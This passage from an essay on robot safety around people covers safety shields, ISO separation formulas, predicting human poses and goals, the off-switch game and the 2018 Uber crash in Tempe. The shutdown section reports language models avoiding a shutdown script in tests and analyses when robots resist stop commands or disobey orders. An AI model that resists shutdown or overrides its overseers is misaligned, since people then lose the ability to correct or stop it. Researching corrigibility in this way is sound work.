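
X(t) = {x(t) : x(0) in X₀, u in U, w in W}

Here x(t) is the state at time t, and X₀ is the set of possible starting states. U contains every input the person or robot could apply, and W contains every possible disturbance. A person's inputs are movements, and the designer assumes only a maximum speed for them. Software usually can't calculate the reachable set exactly, so it calculates a larger set that is certain to contain it. The software represents the space around each body part as a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, because checking whether two capsules overlap is quick.

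A safety shield is a separate check that overrides any robot action it cannot show to be safe. SARA shield, built by Thumm and colleagues, runs at every control step. When the robot's planner proposes a move, the shield adds a braking manoeuvre to bring the robot to a complete stop. It then checks whether the robot, while moving and braking, could enter any space the person could reach in that time. If not, the robot makes the move. If it could, the robot carries out the braking manoeuvre that the shield approved at the previous step.

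Suppose a robot is moving towards a man at 1 metre per second and needs 0.4 seconds and 20 cm to stop. Its next move would take 0.1 seconds and cover 10 cm. In the 0.5 seconds it takes to make that move and then stop, the man could cover 80 cm at 1.6 metres per second, so the move is safe if the two are more than 110 cm apart. They are 120 cm apart, so the robot moves. If the man steps towards it at full speed, the gap shrinks to 94 cm, which is too small for another move. The robot then brakes, which the first calculation already allowed for, and stops 10 cm from him.

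The robot starts from a standstill and always has an approved way to stop, so it remains safe at every later step. This is true however bad the planner is, so a designer could use a language model or a self-play policy. But it is true only if the sensors locate the person within a known error and delay, and nobody moves faster than the assumed speed limit. If the limit were 2 metres per second, the man could cover a metre in half a second, and the first move would have failed the check.

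The basic version of the shield also treats a stopped robot as safe, but an arm may stop with someone's hand trapped under it, and a humanoid that cuts power to its legs may fall on someone.

### Distances and forces in the industrial standards

ISO 10218-2:2025 (*Robotics*) is the international standard for industrial robot applications. It includes most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that work beside people. It avoids the term "collaborative robot" because safety depends on the whole application. For example, an arm that safely hands someone a sponge may not be safe when it holds a knife.

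The standard covers two ways to protect people near a moving robot. Speed and separation monitoring keeps the robot far enough from people to stop before anyone reaches it. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it too weak to injure. The annex on separation distances is mandatory, while the one listing contact limits is advisory.

A related standard, ISO 13855, gives the basic formula for the distance between a hazard and the point where a sensor detects somebody:

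S = (K × T) + D + Z

K is the person's approach speed, and T is the time from detection until the machine is safe. D is how far the person could reach past the sensor before it detects them, and Z allows for measurement errors and the sensor's limits.

DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, works this out for a robot watched from above by a camera or laser scanner. K is the standard walking speed of 1,600 mm per second and T is 0.3 seconds, so a person could walk 480 mm before the robot stops. A sensor that can detect an object 55 mm wide will typically notice an upper arm but may miss the forearm and hand, which leaves a reach of 388 mm. Adding 50 mm for position error and 55 mm for the size of object the sensor can detect gives

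S = 480 + 388 + 50 + 55 = 973 mm.

A sensor that detects only objects of 70 mm or more might miss the whole arm, so the allowance for reach rises to 850 mm and the total to 1,450 mm. The better sensor therefore saves 477 mm. A perfect prediction that the person will not walk towards the robot could save only the 480 mm allowed for walking, so improving the sensor may be an easier way to save about the same space.

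A robot that moves towards a person needs more room. Motion and Mechatronics' *Safety Standard EN ISO 13855 for the Positioning of Safeguards* (2025) explains that the 2024 edition adds a term for how far the hazard itself travels. If the robot moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and brakes evenly over the next 0.2 seconds, it travels 200 mm, and the required distance rises from 973 to 1,173 mm.

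Power and force limiting depends on how hard the robot could hit somebody. The energy of a moving robot part is

E = ½ × m × v²

where m is the mass behind the contact and v is the speed. A mass of 8 kg moving at 0.25 metres per second carries 0.25 joules, and doubling the speed quadruples the energy. At the same speed, a mass of 80 kg carries 2.5 joules. Thumm and colleagues therefore criticise a rule in the final draft of ISO 10218-2 that treats any contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe. They point to evidence that heavy robots can exceed the contact limits at that speed, and note that the rule allows only blunt shapes.

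The harm also depends on whether the person can move away. Thumm and colleagues cite experiments in which people could safely withstand forces up to 20 times higher when they were free to move than when the robot clamped them against something. Their shield uses reachable sets to check whether the robot could trap someone, and slows the robot more if it could. It would therefore slow the robot more if the robot could trap the man against the counter, regardless of what he is cooking.

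### Whether a predicted intention counts

None of these standards appears to let a designer shorten the distance because the robot has inferred what somebody intends, though they do account for how people are moving. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) describes the ISO/TS 15066 formula as requiring designers who can't monitor a person's speed to assume 1.6 metres per second at distances above half a metre and 2 metres per second closer in.

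ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of ISO 13855, has separate calculations for known and unknown directions of approach. A direction could be known because a fence leaves only one way in. The standard defines speed and separation control by the "detected position" of body parts, and a note in ISO's 2022 draft added their speed and direction of approach. A sensor can measure position, speed and direction without inferring the person's goal.

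Anyone who wanted to rely on a prediction of intent for safety would also have to show that it rarely fails. Another standard, ISO 13849-1, sorts safety functions into performance levels by how often they fail dangerously. Robots that work near people commonly need level d, which requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. The kitchen robot in the earlier example accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance of contact on each pass. At one pass a minute, it would average 6,000 contacts per million hours.

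These industrial rules do not cover home robots. ISO 10218 applies to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and not to medical or personal healthcare uses. ISO 13855 does not cover children under 14, or people who are running, jumping or falling. Personal care robots have their own standard, ISO 13482, and ISO has begun work on another, ISO 25785-1, for robots that must actively balance, such as humanoids. There seems to be no sign that predicted intent will count as a safety measure under either standard. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that safety standards for humanoids working without fences are nowhere near ready.

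### Put predicted poses inside the shield

Assuming that people may move at full speed in any direction makes robots stop more often than necessary. In April 2026, Thumm, Frei and colleagues published a new version of SARA shield that instead predicts where a person's joints will be, without inferring a goal (*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*).

Two cameras film the person. A neural network locates 13 joints in each image and estimates its own uncertainty, and the software combines the two views into a three-dimensional pose. A second network uses the last 50 poses, which cover two seconds, to predict the next ten, which cover 0.4 seconds. Conformal prediction then draws a sphere around each predicted joint that should contain the real joint 99.99% of the time. The shield checks the robot's path against these spheres instead of the space a person could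 reach at full speed.

Another check detects images and movements unlike those in the networks' training data. When this happens, the software briefly reuses its previous prediction, which reduced the share of moments without enough valid poses by 24%. However, Thumm and colleagues acknowledge that the conformal guarantee was not calibrated for reused predictions.

They tested the method on Human3.6M, a public collection of recorded human movement. They estimated how often it would fail dangerously by replaying its failed predictions at 265 billion random positions around a simulated robot arm. The last column gives an upper limit on that rate, with 99.999% confidence.

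| Method | Median volume around a joint | Joints outside their sphere, per million | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume any movement up to 2 metres per second | 0.686 m³ | 5 | 0.16 |
| Conformal, separate threshold for each joint and moment | 0.090 m³ | 160 | 0.95 |
| Conformal, one threshold for all | 0.413 m³ | 1 | 0.02 |
| Network's own uncertainty, no conformal correction | 0.011 m³ | 6,800 | 16,100 |

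The main version, in the second row, has a volume 7.6 times smaller than under the standard assumption. This only halves the radius of the sphere, from about 55 to 28 cm, but the 27 cm difference could determine whether a robot can keep working beside someone. The last row is strong evidence that designers should not rely on a network's own estimate of its uncertainty.

The main version only just meets the limit of one dangerous failure per million hours, and the result depends heavily on where people stand. Thumm and colleagues calculate it as

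failures per hour = N × P(F) × P(D | F)

N is the number of checks per hour, which is 900,000 at one every 4 milliseconds. P(F) is the probability that at least one joint leaves its sphere, about 1.3%, and P(D | F) is the probability that this leads to a dangerous contact. Together, the first two figures give about 11,700 failed predictions an hour. The system meets the limit because, when a prediction failed in the simulation, a person was almost never where a dangerous contact could result.

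The simulated person was in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes an hour. If someone worked there for the whole hour and dangerous failures rose in proportion, their upper limit would be about 25 per million hours. A designer would have to repeat the calculation for the robot's actual workplace.

The test data came from only one person's recordings, and the calibration data came from half of another person's. Thumm and colleagues also removed test movements faster than 2 metres per second, so the result does not cover somebody who lunges or falls. Of every million joints, 160 were outside their spheres, more than the 100 that the 99.99% target allows.

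In trials with a real arm, the robot always stopped before the operator reached it, but the paper does not give the number of trials. Thumm and colleagues acknowledge that the failure rate alone is not enough for level d. The system has no backup if its single chain of cameras and software fails, and it assumes that only one person is present. The system is the most promising attempt here to put prediction inside a formal safety check, but it again makes the robot's safety depend on predicting people.

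### When every path looks unsafe

Designers can also reduce needless stops with less ambitious methods. Bricher and Müller's robot slows to a speed at which contact with the nearest body part would be tolerable. This cut the time for a screwing task by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment, though they describe their system as a feasibility study. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) uses measurements of a person's acceleration to predict the smallest gap between them and the robot while it brakes. A version that adjusted the robot's speed strayed 63% less from its planned path than the paper's other method.

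This approach is harder to use in crowds. Suppose a woman is walking down the middle of a corridor 3 metres wide. At 1.6 metres per second, she could reach any point in a circle 3.2 metres across within one second, and that circle covers the full width of the corridor. A robot that needs a second to get past her will wait, even though she would happily step aside.

Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause described this as the freezing robot problem in 2010. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) reports an argument that even perfect predictions of each person's movement would not solve it. Suppose two people are walking towards a robot with a gap of 50 cm between them, and the robot is 60 cm wide. If the robot knew exactly where they would walk without it, it would find no way through. People get through such gaps because others make room, so the robot has to predict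 how people will respond to it.

Trautman (2017) warns in *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* that a planner that treats people and the robot as independent tends to be overcautious or overaggressive. He proposes planning their paths together, accounting for how flexible each is about its path. Joint planning again risks the failure seen in the simulated merge, where the robot moved in front of an aggressive driver because it expected the driver to slow down.

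A robot can avoid some of these situations without expecting anyone to make room. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where a robot would get stuck or obstruct people and steers it round that area. In difficult scenes, the robot froze over 80% less often than with earlier methods. This works only if there is another route, so it fails in a corridor that is full from wall to wall.

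A shield would stop a robot that wrongly expected people to make room, but a shield that checked everywhere people could go would also stop the robot whenever the crowd was dense. A small, light robot with power and force limiting could still move slowly through the crowd, because bumping into someone would do no harm. A heavy delivery robot may have to wait.

### Assume that people behave reasonably

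Waiting isn't practical for a car on a motorway, where any vehicle could swerve into the next lane. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a compromise called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. The car guards against everything other drivers might reasonably do, but not everything they physically could do.

For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

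d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is the most it might accelerate before responding. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, and B is the hardest the front car is expected to brake. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, ρ is 0.5 seconds, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. This distance depends on what the designer expects of the car in front. With the other values unchanged, it falls to 32 metres if the designer expects that car to brake no harder than 6 metres per second squared, and rises to 65 metres if that car could stop dead, for example by hitting a fallen tree.

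*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof that RSS prevents collisions in the direction of travel, but the proof does not establish that real drivers stay within the limits. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) notes that there would be no accidents if every car followed the rules, and that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a society accepts. A merge that seems normal to a driver in one city might alarm a driver in another.

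IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, takes a similar approach. It sets out the assumptions a developer must consider about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users in different situations, such as how hard they may brake or how quickly they respond. It does not set values for these assumptions, so two companies could follow it and still keep different distances from other road users.

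Both RSS and IEEE 2846 rely on assumptions about how people behave, although these are much simpler than a theory of mind. Engineers can measure how hard drivers brake without knowing why they brake, so these assumptions are easier to check than inferred goals. But a child who chases a ball into the road may violate them, and rules about responsibility don't protect the child even though they may clear the car of blame.

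Industrial separation distances also depend on assumptions about how people behave. The DGUV guidance reports tests in which 20 people worked beside a virtual robot, and their movements supported the standard speeds for walking and reaching. However, somebody running at 3 metres per second would cover 90 cm in the 0.3 seconds for which the formula allows 48 cm. People can also get round sensors. In another test, 41 of 43 school pupils aged at least 14 crawled under a detection zone 30 cm above the floor, but only one could do so when the zone was lowered to 20 cm. The guidance warns that some workers will enter a detection zone if they lose little time by doing so. A designer who wants to protect everybody has to consider what people might do, even if the robot never infers anyone's intent.

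### What distance and force cannot cover

Suppose a woman asks a household robot for "the white tablets". The robot crosses the room slowly, keeps its distance, and gently places a packet in her hand. It has met every limit on speed, separation and force, even if the tablets are the wrong ones and make her seriously ill.

A designer could require the robot to check the name on the packet against her prescription. Like looking up an allergy, this would prevent many mistakes without any inference about her mind. But if the tablets belong to her husband, she may be fetching them for him or may have mistaken them for her own. Refusing would protect her if she is mistaken, but could leave him without medicine if she is fetching them for him. To protect both of them, the robot needs to find out what she is trying to do and whose tablets she thinks they are.

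## Ask, respond and defer instead of only watching

A robot holding the white tablets could learn more by asking the woman who they are for than by watching her. Most methods so far treat the robot as an observer that works out what somebody wants and then acts. Jung thinks this is the wrong starting point.

### Three assumptions about understanding people

Jung describes somebody in a hallway who raises a hand and moves it from side to side. On the usual account, an observer sees the movement, infers that the person intends a greeting, and waves back. Jung finds three assumptions in this account. The "inside-out" assumption is that meaning starts in a hidden mental state and travels outwards through behaviour. The "mentalizing" assumption is that people can understand each other only by inferring those states. The "sufficiency" assumption is that the behaviour and its context contain everything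 a passive observer needs. The children who heard about Maxi's chocolate were passive observers, since they took no part in the story.

Jung draws on research into conversation, which studies how people make their actions understandable to each other from moment to moment. On this view, a raised hand becomes a greeting when the other person responds to it as one. He wants robots to learn how to enter an interaction, keep it going and repair it when it goes wrong. Everything such a robot does is also a test, because it sees how the person responds and changes course if the response is not the one it expected.

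Some of the earlier evidence supports Jung. More watching could not show whether the woman in the corridor wanted tea or had mixed up the doors, and in the experiments by Eyal and colleagues, talking to people improved accuracy, while trying to imagine their point of view did not. But Jung reports no experiment of his own. One of his main examples is the 2016 car that planned around drivers' reactions, which he cites as modelling social dynamics instead of internal states, but that car relied on a model of what the driver wanted. He also grants that theory of mind has brought major advances, but claims that progress will level off if robots depend on it.

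The main difficulty for safety is that a robot can correct a mistake only if its first action hasn't already done harm. A robot that wrongly waves back causes an awkward moment, but if it passes too close behind the man at the counter, the first sign of its mistake may be a collision. A designer can often avoid this by making the first move harmless. For example, the robot could hold up the packet and read out the name on it before letting go, so that the woman can correct any mistake before she takes it.

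### Ask a question that separates the possibilities

The wording of a question matters as much as the decision to ask. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the woman is fetching her husband's tablets for him and a 10% chance that she has mistaken them for her own. If the robot asks "Are these the ones you want?", she will say yes in both cases, so her answer won't change the odds.

"Who are they for?" works better because it is about her goal, which she knows, and the robot can compare her answer with the name on the packet. Suppose she answers "me" 99% of the time if she is mistaken and 1% of the time if she is not. That answer raises the probability of a mistake from 10% to about 92%.

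Questions also take effort to answer. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, give the example of someone who says "I want oatmeal for breakfast". The robot still doesn't know whether to use milk or water, which toppings to prepare, or in what order to do things. Answering a question about each would be tiresome, and some people would find it hard to answer because of a disability or because they are busy talking to somebody else.

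### Act so that people show their goal

Ghose and colleagues have the robot arrange matters so that the person's next action is informative. A salad and a stew share many ingredients, so watching somebody fetch a tomato says little about which one they are making. Watching them put kale into a bowl or a pan says a lot. Ghose and colleagues call such a situation a critical decision point, and measure how informative it is with

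M(s, H) = sum of D(πᵢ, πⱼ) over every pair of goals i and j

where s is the situation, H is what has happened so far, and πᵢ gives the probability of each next action for a person with goal i. D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. One possible measure runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common. If people making salad and people making stew are equally likely to fetch the tomato, D is 0. If 95% of the first group and 5% of the second would put the kale in the bowl, D is 0.9. Starting from even odds, the robot would then be 95% sure of salad once the kale went into the bowl.

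The robot looks four moves ahead and chooses an action that is useful for many of the possible meals and should lead to an informative moment. In the kale example, it fetches the remaining ingredients and leaves the person to combine them.

In simulation, a robot and a simulated cook took turns making 30 recipes, which needed 18.7 steps on average if neither wasted a move. They took 0.70 extra steps with this method, compared with 7.02 extra steps with a method that maximises the information gained, 9.46 with an earlier version of the same approach that ignored what had already happened, and 11.0 with one that updates its belief and acts on the most likely goal. The robot's aim had two parts: seeking information and choosing actions that would do little harm if its guess was wrong. Results got worse when Ghose and colleagues removed either part. The second part would also be useful in a robot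 that fetches medicine.

The evidence from real robots is more limited. One of the researchers played the cook for two recipes, and the new method took one extra step on one recipe and three on the other, while the other methods took seven to ten. The team also tested a game of hide-and-seek, in which the robot showed itself to make the hider flee and then moved out of sight to watch where the hider went. With a researcher steering the hider, the robot caught it after about 27 time steps, compared with about 66 when it searched at random and 51 when it only chased. Startling people to learn their plans is acceptable in a game, but a robot shouldn't do it near a hot stove.

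Ghose and colleagues assume that people act rationally, make no mistakes and keep the same goal throughout. In one of their examples, the robot infers whether a cook is making oatmeal or a parfait from whether she reaches for salt or sugar. If she picked up the salt by mistake, the robot would conclude that she wanted oatmeal. The method identifies people's goals quickly, but these assumptions prevent it from detecting a false belief.

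### Compare two pictures of the scene

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* deals with beliefs directly. Its robot is an arm mounted on a wheelchair for people with severe motor impairments. When the arm won't do something, the user asks why, for example "Why can you not grasp the greenish cup?" A language model matches the user's words to the robot's records and looks for one of five explanations:

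- The robot has no record of that kind of object.
- It knows the kind of object but has not detected one in the scene.
- Nobody has trained it to perform the action.
- It can perform the action, but something else has to happen first.
- There is no disagreement, and it can do what the user wants.

The user can accept the explanation or contradict it. If she insists that the cup is there, a vision-language model checks the camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If she says the microwave is open but the robot has it recorded as closed, the robot changes its record.

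The team tested parts of the system on 40 episodes, running each three times. It correctly explained every failure to find an object and 79% of the failures caused by an unmet condition, and it suggested a suitable recovery 78% of the time. Many of the errors came from odd names in the robot's records. For example, a kitchen cabinet was listed under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the model sometimes took for an Ikea bag. Adding a dictionary of such names raised the 79% to 92%. One of the researchers and the language model that had produced the answers both graded them, and their grades agreed closely. The team has not yet tested whether the explanations help users.

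This procedure settles disagreements about the scene largely in the user's favour. That is right when the robot has failed to see a cup. But if the woman with the tablets says "But those are mine!", a robot that corrected its records to match would replace a true belief with her false one. Comparing the two pictures shows that they differ, but the robot needs other evidence, such as the label or the prescription, to tell which is right. The procedure also starts only when the user notices a problem, so somebody who hasn't seen the ball on the floor won't ask about it.

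### When a robot has a reason to wait

A designer can also let the person decide whether the robot goes ahead. This idea comes from the theory of assistance games, in which a person and a robot share a reward function that only the person knows. The robot tries to maximize that reward and treats the person's actions as evidence about the reward function. This gives the robot a reason to watch, ask and wait without a separate rule for each.

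*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied this to a robot that could prevent a person from switching it off. The robot is considering an action. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +1 to the person with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. The person knows which, but makes the wrong decision with probability e.

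| Robot's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person | 1 − e | −e | 0.6 − e |

If the person never errs, waiting is worth 0.6 and is the best choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, however confident the robot is, because she stops the robot only when stopping is better.

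With a fallible person, the robot waits only if 0.6 − e is more than 0.2, which means it must believe that e is below 0.4. More generally, if the probability that the action is good is p, and p is above one half, acting is worth 2p − 1 and waiting is worth p − e. The robot therefore waits only if

e < 1 − p.

The robot defers only if it thinks the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. If it is 99% sure it is right, it will override someone who errs 2% of the time.

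Deference derived this way therefore depends on a model of the person too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the Boltzmann-rational model for human error, though they write the rationality coefficient as the reciprocal of β, the coefficient that determined how much the robot inferred from the woman's footsteps. With outcomes worth +1 and −1, the probability that she errs is e = 1 / (1 + exp(β)). At β = 1, she errs about 27% of the time and the robot in the example waits. At β = 0.3, she errs about 43% of the time and the robot acts without giving her the chance to stop it.

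Sometimes a robot should override the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a lone toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. They also show that making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem, because a robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants does less for its user. The loss grows with the number of actions available to the robot.

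Higher stakes can make the robot safer, but only up to a point. If a bad action in the example had a value of −10 instead of −1, acting at once would have an average value of −3.4. The robot would wait if e was below about 13%, and would otherwise switch itself off. It would still be dangerous if it was wrongly confident that its action was good.

The game also leaves out false beliefs. The person in it errs at random, and more often when little is at stake. The woman may decide correctly on 95 days out of 100, but on the five days when she mistakes her husband's tablets for her own, she will approve the wrong tablets every time. Waiting for her approval protects her from the robot's mistakes about what she wants, but not from her own mistakes about which tablets are hers.

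### What happens when the robot's model is wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens when the robot has the wrong model. It studies a robot that receives orders and decides whether to follow them, and proves that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person giving them is perfectly rational. With anyone else, a robot that infers what the person wants can do better by sometimes disobeying. As it learns more, it disobeys more, until it follows only the orders it would have chosen itself.

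That result assumes that the robot knows everything the person might care about. In simulations, a robot whose model left something out disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that obeyed blindly. Suppose a man tells the robot to take the long way round the kitchen because a baby is asleep by the short route. If its model doesn't include noise, the robot treats the order as a mistake and takes the short route. Including irrelevant features made the robot more obedient and did less damage than leaving out relevant ones, so Milli and colleagues recommend giving the model too many features rather than too few.

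Milli and colleagues also propose a trial period in which the robot obeys, say, its first ten orders and checks how often the preferences it would infer from a single order would lead it to carry out that order. If its model is adequate, this should happen nearly every time. If it happens less often, the model is probably missing something and the robot should go on obeying. In simulation, the trial period improved the results of robots whose models lacked features and did not worsen the others' results once it was over. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually judge for themselves which orders to follow, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

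Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that this check can fail along with the rest of the software. If a programming error makes the robot record "stop" and "slow down" as the same action, it will seem to predict the person's orders perfectly throughout the trial period, but afterwards it may slow down whenever she tells it to stop.

In his main example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 in half of all cases and −50 in the other half. Only the person knows which case applies. One robot in ten has a plus sign where there should be a minus, so it calculates the −50 as +54. In 5% of all cases, the robot has this error and the risky action is harmful. Those cases alone lower the average result by 2.5. No other case is worth more than 2, so the average is below zero whatever the person does. Adding a stop command that the robot is free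 to weigh up changes nothing, because the faulty robot still expects to gain by carrying on.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) replies to worries of this kind by arguing that a request to stop is evidence that continuing would do harm, so a system that cares about the outcome should usually comply. Thorstad compares such a system to his dog, who drops what he has found in the street when told to, even though he would rather eat it. This is a good answer for a robot that is merely unsure, but it does not help with Carey's faulty robot, which could take the order as proof that the −50 case applies. The robot would then be even more inclined to continue, because it rates that case as the best. Thorstad accepts that a badly confused system might resist, and asks for evidence that such confusion is likely. That is a fair request in an argument about AI in general, but people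 fit stop buttons to guard against unlikely faults.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why a system might not defer. It might not value learning, or it might not be certain that waiting would teach it people's actual preferences. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about their preferences.

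A robot may have a reason not to defer even if its software is perfect and the person is perfectly rational. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that has a piece of code for deleting files. The user knows whether the computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. Running the code has these values:

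| User's system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | 5 |

If all four cases are equally likely and the assistant always waits, the user does best to allow the code only on the new system, which is worth 1 on average. They do better if the assistant runs old-version code without asking and waits only when it has new-version code, which raises the average to 1.75. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the person more information can make the best assistant defer less. This could well happen in a home, where a robot will often have seen something its user hasn't, such as the ball on the floor. If there is time, telling her about the ball is better than overriding her. Garber and colleagues show that a robot can safely leave the decision to a rational person when it can pass on everything it has observed.

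### Make the stop command unconditional

The alternative is to take the decision away from the robot. Suppose the robot in Carey's example must stop when told to, whatever it calculates. The person orders the safe action and tells the robot to stop if it heads for the risky one. A working robot then earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9.

The drawback of deferring is that the person will sometimes stop a robot that was right. Suppose the robot's action is good 95% of the time and the person decides wrongly 10% of the time, with outcomes again valued at +1 and −1. Acting alone then has an expected value of 0.9, and deferring to her lowers it to 0.85. But if a fault means that only 30% of the robot's actions are good, acting alone has an expected value of −0.4, and deferring raises it to 0.2. Deferring is therefore better overall if the chance of such a fault is above 1 in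 13. If bad actions did ten times as much harm, deferring would be better even without any faults.

Instructing a robot's planner to allow shutdown is not enough. Thorstad describes tests by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which language models working through maths problems learned that a script was about to shut them down. Three models from 2025, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling them to allow it reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at DeepMind later found that three leading models complied fully once the request explained how to shut down, or why. None of these models was controlling a robot, and clearer wording evidently helps. Still, a designer who uses a language model to plan a robot's movements should not rely on the same model to obey the stop command.

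Carey recommends a small, separate module, with code simple enough to verify, that watches for the command and overrides everything else. On a robot with a safety shield, the module should trigger the braking manoeuvre the shield has already approved, rather than cut the power.

A robot that plans far ahead might still avoid situations in which the module could stop it. In another version of Carey's example, the faulty robot takes a route on which the command doesn't work. Giving it a large reward for stopping makes it stop when nothing is wrong. Giving it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing makes it indifferent, but then even a tiny benefit from avoiding the button is enough to make it do so. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes another approach, in which the system plans as though nobody will interrupt it and so has no reason to prevent interruptions. This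 would suit most household robots, whose planners don't need to model the stop button.

Building a highly capable system that stops reliably is harder. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to get their own stop button pressed or keep it from being pressed, even when doing so leaves them worse off in other ways. One response is to train agents to have no preference about how long they run. Thorstad points out that this makes them less useful. In a simple game where extending play from two steps to five lets an agent collect more coins, one trained this way would choose at random between the short and long games, however many coins the long one offered.

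An unconditional stop also works only if somebody gives the command. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a stricter standard, proposed by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, under which a system must also ensure that people tell it to stop whenever carrying on would do more harm than good. The robot with the tablets would have to read the name on the packet aloud, because if the woman thinks the tablets are hers, she has no reason to stop the robot unless she hears her husband's name.

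## Learn from accidents and from use on public roads

Self-driving cars are the largest test so far of machines that predict what people will do, and companies in the United States have had to report their crashes to the federal government since 2021. A crash can happen because the car fails to see or recognise somebody, does not consider something they might do, infers the wrong intent from what they are doing, or brakes too late. Better intent inference would mainly help with the third of these causes.

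### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an operator at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

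The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and then predicted its path from the typical goal of that class and its past movement. It usually assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along the lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" object and treated it as stationary. It also assigned no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crossing, but could still predict that they would cross if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian and tracking their speed. Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored its earlier positions.

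| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
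| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path |

The car detected Herzberg in plenty of time but never recognised her as a pedestrian. This error was so harmful because the car used an object's class to determine its goal, and no class had the goal of walking across the road there. The NTSB found that the design did not allow for jaywalking. Herzberg was like the person in the corridor heading for door C, a destination missing from the robot's list.

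Simply assuming that she would keep moving as before would probably have worked better. The car was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, and it could have stopped in about 42 metres within the braking limits Uber had set.

The response also failed. When the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. It relied on the operator to step in, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not to make it less severe. By then it was too late to prevent the collision, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit the pedestrian.

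The prediction failure was only part of the cause. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's poor safety practices among the contributing factors. She had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

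The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real results might have been worse. Still, this is good evidence for a separate safety check, because the braking system only had to detect that Herzberg and the car were on course to collide.

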